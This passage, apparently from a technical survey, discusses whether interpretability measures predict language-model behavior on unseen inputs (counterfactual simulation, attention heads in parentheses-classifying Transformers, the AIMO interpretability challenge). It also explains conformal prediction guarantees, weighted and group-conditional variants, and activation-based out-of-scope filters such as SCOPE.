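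The two-number network from the beginning shows why. Its input determines its answer, so copying the whole input from one run into another always reproduces the first run's answer. Copying (2, 5) gives 5, which is right, and copying (−5, −3) gives 0, which is wrong. In both cases the swapped run matches the network's own answer, so the score is perfect whether or not that answer is right. A useful variable must affect the answer and come from a step that the model sometimes fails to carry out.

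This may explain the modest results on MMLU. Its questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the high-level model covers only the format they share, in which the network chooses the position of an option and then writes its letter. A network that chooses the wrong option could still turn it into a letter in the usual way.

A task can also have more than one mechanism. PriceTag's program checks the price against a lower and an upper limit. When the lower check failed, Llama seemed to answer "no" without using the upper one. The researchers noticed this and could adapt their test, but a tester who assumed that both checks always matter would report false mismatches.

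### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a result that complicates this claim in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. Every training string either satisfied both rules, as (()) does, or satisfied neither, as (() does. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like these. The unfamiliar test strings, such as ))((, satisfied only the counting rule, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

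A string breaks the nesting rule at any token where more parentheses have closed than opened. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string attended mainly to these tokens, or mainly to the others. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of token on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, 68 percent had such a head.

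The head test also predicted the behavior of models left out of the fitting, with an AUROC of 0.85, but a prediction from training settings alone, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. For models with a combination of settings that the predictor hadn't seen, the head test did better, scoring 0.73 while the training settings scored 0.54, which is close to guessing.

To test whether the heads caused the behavior, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads always favored the rule-breaking tokens then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. In other models, the head's preference depended on whether the last token broke the rule. These models followed the nesting rule more after the change, so their heads had been reducing rule-following even though the presence of such heads predicted it.

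A second experiment used 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions. The training data fit both the correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". On unfamiliar sentences, about 76 percent of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary followed the correct rule, compared with roughly 40 percent of the rest. This association was weaker than in the parentheses experiment, and ablating the heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

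### Does a useful measure have to be causal?

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model will follow on a kind of input it hasn't seen. Their method doesn't score individual inputs. To establish which patterns go with which rule, it also needs many models with known behavior, which a tester with one large model doesn't have. A pattern that merely accompanies a rule can be enough for comparing models, just as a symptom can identify a disease without causing it.

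For single inputs, the cleanest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, because they trained the same kind of probe at different places. Over the ten shifted settings, probes on the located causal variables had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the prompt and 0.68 on background variables, which the high-level model treats as irrelevant. Causal location therefore helps on average, but background variables did better in three settings. On reworded name-completion prompts, for instance, their AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the causal variable.

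The parentheses models also show that a part may play a different role on new inputs than on the ones used in a causal test. Ablating attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. A quarter of the heads whose preference depended on the last token also switched to favoring rule-breaking tokens on the unfamiliar strings.

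Counterfactual simulation only partly guards against this. The swapped runs are always on tested prompts, so a high score shows that the new input's value for position works on those prompts, but not that the model used this value to answer the new one. The model could compute position in the usual way and still get its answer from something else, which would be a false match. A tester could look for this by also copying values from tested prompts into the run on the new prompt.

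Some mechanisms might not show up on the tested inputs at all. Among the one-layer parentheses models, 18 accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening parenthesis. They didn't apply this rule to familiar strings, where it would have misclassified about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A causal model that explains the correct answers on tested inputs would have no variable for the rule. Simulation could still flag the new inputs if the usual variables had failed to form, but nobody ran it on these models.

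### What a tester would have to supply

The main difficulty is that someone has to propose and check a high-level model for each task. Huang and colleagues used programs that earlier research had verified. They hope that automated methods will propose such programs, and they argue that partial knowledge already helps, as with the shared format of the exam questions. DAS also assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the activation, which isn't true of everything a language model represents.

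The researchers also need counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts for which the program predicts what the answer should be after a swap. These are easy to generate for names and prices, but there is no obvious way to construct them for an open-ended request for advice.

Neither DAS nor the simulation trains on wrong answers, which is an advantage because a tester may not have any. But the researchers often chose the layer and token by their AUROC on held-out familiar prompts, and computing AUROC requires some wrong answers. A tester can skip this selection step only where earlier work has already located the variable.

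Simulation takes about N × k forward passes for an answer of N tokens and k tested prompts. For the 98 tokens used in PriceTag, ten tested prompts would take 980 passes, compared with 98 for confidence. Value probing takes about half as many passes as confidence, but it was usually less accurate than simulation. The researchers didn't run the simulation on a 70-billion-weight Llama because it would have needed too much computation.

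### Harder tests in 2026

Results on open-ended behavior are less encouraging, although they don't involve swaps of this kind. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in language models and edited the prompts to explain it. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Models trained on such experiments learned to predict the effects of edits in new settings, which suggests that the behavior was predictable.

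*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that comes closer to the tester's problem. Entrants get an olympiad-level math problem, a model that solves it and a kind of change, such as new numbers in the same problem. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. The contest therefore measures how well a method predicts whether success on one problem will carry over to variations of it.

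For each problem, mathematicians wrote a short program that encodes the solution and generates the variants and their answers. In one geometry problem, the program takes the lengths of a triangle's sides as inputs and applies the angle bisector theorem and several further steps. Such a program could serve as a high-level model for counterfactual simulation. But a language model might solve the problem by different steps, so a researcher would first have to find out whether the program's variables exist inside the language model.

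The organizers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, with at least eight models. Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on one model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so the order could change. The rules also let entrants use token probabilities and other signals from outside the network, so a winning entry wouldn't by itself show that internal mechanisms are the better guide. The contest's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a workshop on December 11, 2026, after the organizers have checked the entries.

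## Conformal prediction and guarantees for inputs beyond the test set

None of the measures described so far comes with a proof of how often it will be wrong on new inputs. Statistical methods can provide one if the new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. For tests that a model either passes or fails, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. Conformal prediction extends it to any score computed from a model, including one computed from its activations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades.

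### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose a model passes 300 tests drawn independently and at random from some source of inputs. If the model failed on 1 percent of that source, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A higher failure rate would make passing them all even less likely. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if a model passes all n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

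The bound holds only for inputs from that source. Passing any number of tests on sums written in digits would not have ruled out the failures that de Varda and colleagues found on sums written in words.

### From a score to a threshold

Split conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer a chosen fraction of the time.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that it gives to y.
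2. Collect n calibration inputs with known right answers, separate from the training data, and compute the score of each right answer.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the n scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration scores and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. An input whose answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of two answers, and an input whose top answer has probability 0.95 gets a set of one.

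The theorem states that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The example has 100 scores, 99 from calibration and one for the new input's right answer. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, since at most 89 calibration scores are then below it, so the probability is 90/100. For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability.

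The proof doesn't depend on any property of the model. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) says that the method works "without any assumptions at all on the model". The method still works with a poor model, but the prediction sets are larger.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. With 99 calibration scores, the true coverage of a particular threshold varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a tester may by chance get a threshold with only 85 percent coverage.

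### Failures concentrated in a few inputs

Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer 95 percent of the time on 95 percent of inputs, and never on the other 5 percent. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so a 90 percent guarantee still holds. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of this pattern in language models, where coverage may be higher than promised on easy prompts and lower on hard ones.

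This is a serious gap for the question of mechanism, because a rare mechanism may handle only a small share of inputs. In the max program, the rare reason accounts for one in 670 accepted triples. A 99 percent guarantee over accepted triples could still hold if every triple accepted for the rare reason were a failure.

A tester would like prediction sets with 90 percent coverage at every individual input. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, showed that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, except by returning useless sets. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) states that this result applies when the feature distribution is continuous, meaning that no exact input has a positive chance of recurring.

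Suppose a tiny region around an input x holds one millionth of the inputs, and a second source is identical to the first except that inside this region the right answer is always some arbitrary y. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs contains nothing from the region 99.9 percent of the time, so the method almost always gets the same data from both sources. If it guarantees 90 percent coverage at x for the second source, it must include y at least 90 percent of the time for that source, and so at least 89.9 percent of the time for the first. The same holds for every possible y, so near x the method has to return nearly every possible answer nearly 90 percent of the time.

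In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for an achievable target between average coverage over all inputs and coverage for each individual input. One candidate is 90 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least 5 percent of inputs. A tester can guarantee this by setting the overall error rate to 0.5 percent, because even if every error fell in one such group, at most 10 percent of that group would be errors. But the prediction sets must then be as large as those for 99.5 percent overall coverage. Weaker targets of this kind are also difficult to achieve without further assumptions.

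### Weighting the tests to match a new source

If the new inputs come from a different source, the simplest repair is to count some calibration scores more than others. Let r(x) be the density ratio, which is how much more common x is in the new source than in the tested one. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed giving calibration score i the weight

r(x_i) / (Σ r(x_j) + r(x)),

where x is the new input. The remaining weight, r(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If all the ratios are 1, this is the ordinary method.

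Suppose the calibration set has 90 short requests and 10 long ones, the long ones always have higher scores, and half of the new requests are long. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest of the ten long scores. A new long request has a 1/11 chance of scoring at or below it, so coverage falls to about 55 percent. Weighted conformal prediction gives each short request a weight of 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5. This raises the threshold to the ninth of the ten long scores, and coverage returns to about 91 percent.

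*KMM-CP* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the right answer depends on the input in the same way in both sources, the density ratio is known, and the new source never produces inputs that the tested source could not. The last assumption is a problem for a tester who wants to go beyond the test set. If all the tests were sums in digits, a sum in words has an infinite ratio. All the weight then goes to the infinite score, so the prediction set contains every possible answer.

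The ratio is also rarely known. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes guarantees for an estimated ratio as an open problem and offers bounds that depend on the size of the estimation error. Large ratios waste data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), the ratio is about 21 in one region and close to 1 elsewhere. In any bound that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set then counts as if it were about 21 times smaller.

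Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that estimating the ratio directly is infeasible for prompts. They turn each prompt into a vector with a separate embedding model and estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, because otherwise one unusual prompt can dominate the total weight. Without this replacement, a new prompt of weight 12 and 100 calibration prompts of weight 1 would put 10.7 percent of the total weight on the infinite score, so a 90 percent set would include every answer. They report more reliable coverage than the standard method on exam questions from different subjects.

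### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Another repair is to calibrate within groups. If a tester sorts inputs by a rule fixed in advance and computes a threshold from each group's own calibration scores, the proof applies to each group separately. At an error rate of 10 percent, each group needs at least nine scores, because with fewer the threshold is infinite.

Guan's localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration inputs near the new one instead of using fixed groups, then adjusts the error rate to preserve the overall coverage guarantee. The prediction sets adapt to each region, but the method doesn't guarantee coverage at each input, because the impossibility results rule that out.

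Gibbs, Cherian and Candès put these ideas in one framework, which *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* adapts to language models. Coverage of 90 percent at every input is equivalent to the condition

E[f(X) · (1{covered} − 0.9)] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{covered} is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. Taking only f = 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction. In the example with 90.25 percent coverage, let f be 1 on the neglected 5 percent of inputs and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is 0.05 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.045, so this function exposes the failure. Nobody can satisfy the condition for every f, but it is possible for all weighted sums of a limited list of features. The threshold then becomes a function of those features, and the groups may overlap. The tester has to list the relevant features beforehand, and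 a failure that none of them picks out remains hidden.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers new data that contain the same groups in unknown proportions. Its method uses a classifier to estimate which group an input belongs to, and the guarantee assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate on average, including within subsets of inputs. In a test of detecting false statements by language models, average recall was close to the target with and without the correction, but recall varied less with the correction.

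### P-values for unusual inputs

Conformal prediction can also flag an unusual input without any right answers. Let the score measure how strange an input looks, and compute it on n trusted inputs that played no part in building the score. The conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 trusted inputs score at least as high as the new one, the new input's p-value is 4/100. By the same ranking argument, an input from the trusted source gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. This gives a proven guarantee for the practice of letting 99 percent of held-back inputs pass.

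The p-values of several new inputs depend on one another because they share a trusted set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that this dependence is positive, so a tester can control the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. They also constructed p-values that hold for the tester's particular trusted set, not only on average over possible sets.

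*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that anomalies in the trusted set usually make the test too lenient. If 5 of the 99 trusted inputs were anomalous and scored above all the others, a typical new anomaly would rank among those five and get a p-value of about 0.03 or 0.04, so the test would miss it at a 1 percent threshold.

A low p-value doesn't mean that the model will fail on the input. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared eight supply-chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard indicators detected a shift on all eight, but coverage fell by less than 1 percent on some tasks and by more than 70 percent on others. The correlation between the indicators and the size of the fall was at most 0.19.

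### Where internal similarity could enter

The most direct use of an internal measure is as the score. Any of the activation distances described earlier gives a conformal p-value and so bounds the rate of false alarms. This bound holds whether or not the score measures mechanism. A program that gave every input a random score and flagged the top 5 percent would flag 5 percent of trusted inputs, as guaranteed, and only 5 percent of anomalies. A score that measures mechanism can improve only the share of anomalies caught.

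An internal measure could instead supply the weights, so that tests the model handled similarly to the new input count more. But the theorem requires a density ratio, not a similarity. A tester could estimate this ratio as Lin and colleagues do, but from the model's own activations instead of a separate embedding. The guarantee would then need the new assumption that inputs with the same activation have the same distribution of scores in both sources. A false match can violate this assumption. In the translation example of Lee and colleagues, an input about a female doctor could produce the same activation as the tested inputs about male doctors, although it needs a different Spanish article.

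Using the measure to form groups could bring the guarantee closest to the original proposal. If the groups separated the model's mechanisms, the tester would get a coverage bound for each one. In the max program, the groups could be defined by whether the first unit's output is above zero, which is true for only one of the two reasons for accepting. Collecting the minimum of nine examples of the rare reason would take about 6,000 accepted triples. A mechanism that never occurs in the tests would have no group. As before, the proof does not depend on the measure, since it would also hold for groups formed by tossing a coin.

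The guarantee can also fail while the model and its inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small language models on exam questions under one setting and used them under another. The settings differed in the numerical precision of the weights and in the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. With matching settings, coverage was 90.2 percent against a target of 90 percent. With different settings, it averaged 63.9 percent and fell as low as 50.8 percent.

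Changing the temperature alone can remove the right answer from a prediction set. Suppose two possible answers have logits 1 and 0, the second is right, and the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.25. At temperature 1 the second answer has probability 0.27 and is included. At temperature 0.5 it has probability 0.12 and is excluded. The network's computation up to the logits is the same in both cases, so any measure of its similarity would give a perfect match.

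### A conformal filter on hidden layers

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a guarantee on a language model's activations. Like Shaheen and Mendelson, Li, Wang and colleagues built a filter for off-topic requests. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to distinguish in-scope requests from a sample of out-of-scope ones, and they kept the layer where the probe worked best. They then set the threshold using only separate in-scope requests, so the guarantee limits how often the filter rejects similar in-scope requests.

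The table shows the share of new inputs that the filter rejected when it used the probe or one of two distance scores on the same layer.

| In-scope inputs | New inputs | Linear probe | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% | 67% |
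| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 4% | 18% | 9% |
| The same 38 kinds | Paraphrases of in-scope requests | 13% | 100% | 73% |

The false rejection rate on new film reviews was about 5 percent, and the filter caught inputs from clearly different sources. In the last row, Mahalanobis distance rejected every paraphrase, even though the paraphrases had the same intent as the originals and the service should have answered them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paraphrases weren't exchangeable with the calibration requests. Another language model wrote them, and its style may have caused the rejections.

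The filter also let through most of what it should have stopped when the boundary was fine. On the 39 unsupported kinds of banking request, the probe rejected fewer inputs than it rejected from the same source in the first row. (In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on this dataset, so the result seems to depend heavily on the setup.)

A decent AUROC doesn't ensure any detection at a guaranteed threshold. In the newsgroup row, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but rejected none of the foreign inputs. They scored higher than most newsgroup posts, but the most unusual posts, which set the threshold, scored higher still.

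Li and colleagues also tested whole streams of requests. They kept a running score that starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance. If a filter rejects 5 percent of in-scope requests and the designers expect it to reject half of a foreign stream, each rejection multiplies the score by 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. For an in-scope stream the expected multiplier is at most 1, which keeps the chance of the score ever reaching 20 at 5 percent or less. Weak signals can add up over a stream, so although Mahalanobis distance rejected only 18 percent of the unsupported banking requests, it identified the stream as foreign in 76 percent of trials.

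*SCOPE* measured whether inputs came from a different source, not whether the model answered them correctly. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes a similar detector for specialized language models. Its score is closer to ablation, since it is based on how much of the model's internal activity one can randomly switch off before the model's behavior changes. The detector's guarantee is also a bound on false alarms.

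### Coverage of answers, and prediction of behavior

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether right answers are covered on shifted data. They sampled up to 50 answers to each exam question. For each answer, they read next-token probabilities from the activations in each layer, with and without the question in the prompt, and measured how much the question raised the answer's probability. Half of the answer's reliability score came from this measure and half from how often the model gave that answer.

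When Wang and colleagues calibrated and tested on questions about the same subjects, the prediction sets missed the right answer 8.7 percent of the time, against a target of 10 percent. When they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, the miss rate averaged 11.9 percent over five models, compared with 14.4 percent for an earlier method that doesn't use the model's layers. The sets were also smaller, with 1.80 answers on average instead of 2.17. Wang and colleagues don't state the target error rate for this comparison, but both methods would have failed to meet a target of 10 percent. They say that internal scores don't restore the formal guarantee under distribution shift. No threshold helps when none of the sampled answers is right.

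Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would eventually do. They accepted a prediction only if the probe's confidence exceeded a threshold, which they set to the lowest value at which 90 percent of the accepted predictions were right on held-out data. This rule differs from split conformal prediction, whose theorem bounds errors over all inputs rather than among the accepted ones.

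On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probes were confident about 83 percent of the prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse with over 90 percent accuracy. Ashok and May also used the probes' predictions in place of the model's written-out reasoning on classification tasks. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 percent on average when they trained and calibrated the probes on datasets other than the one they tested on, and didn't drop when they used data from the same dataset.

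However, the probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can use only knowledge that the activations already encode, and a model that doesn't know the right answer may not encode that its own answer is wrong.
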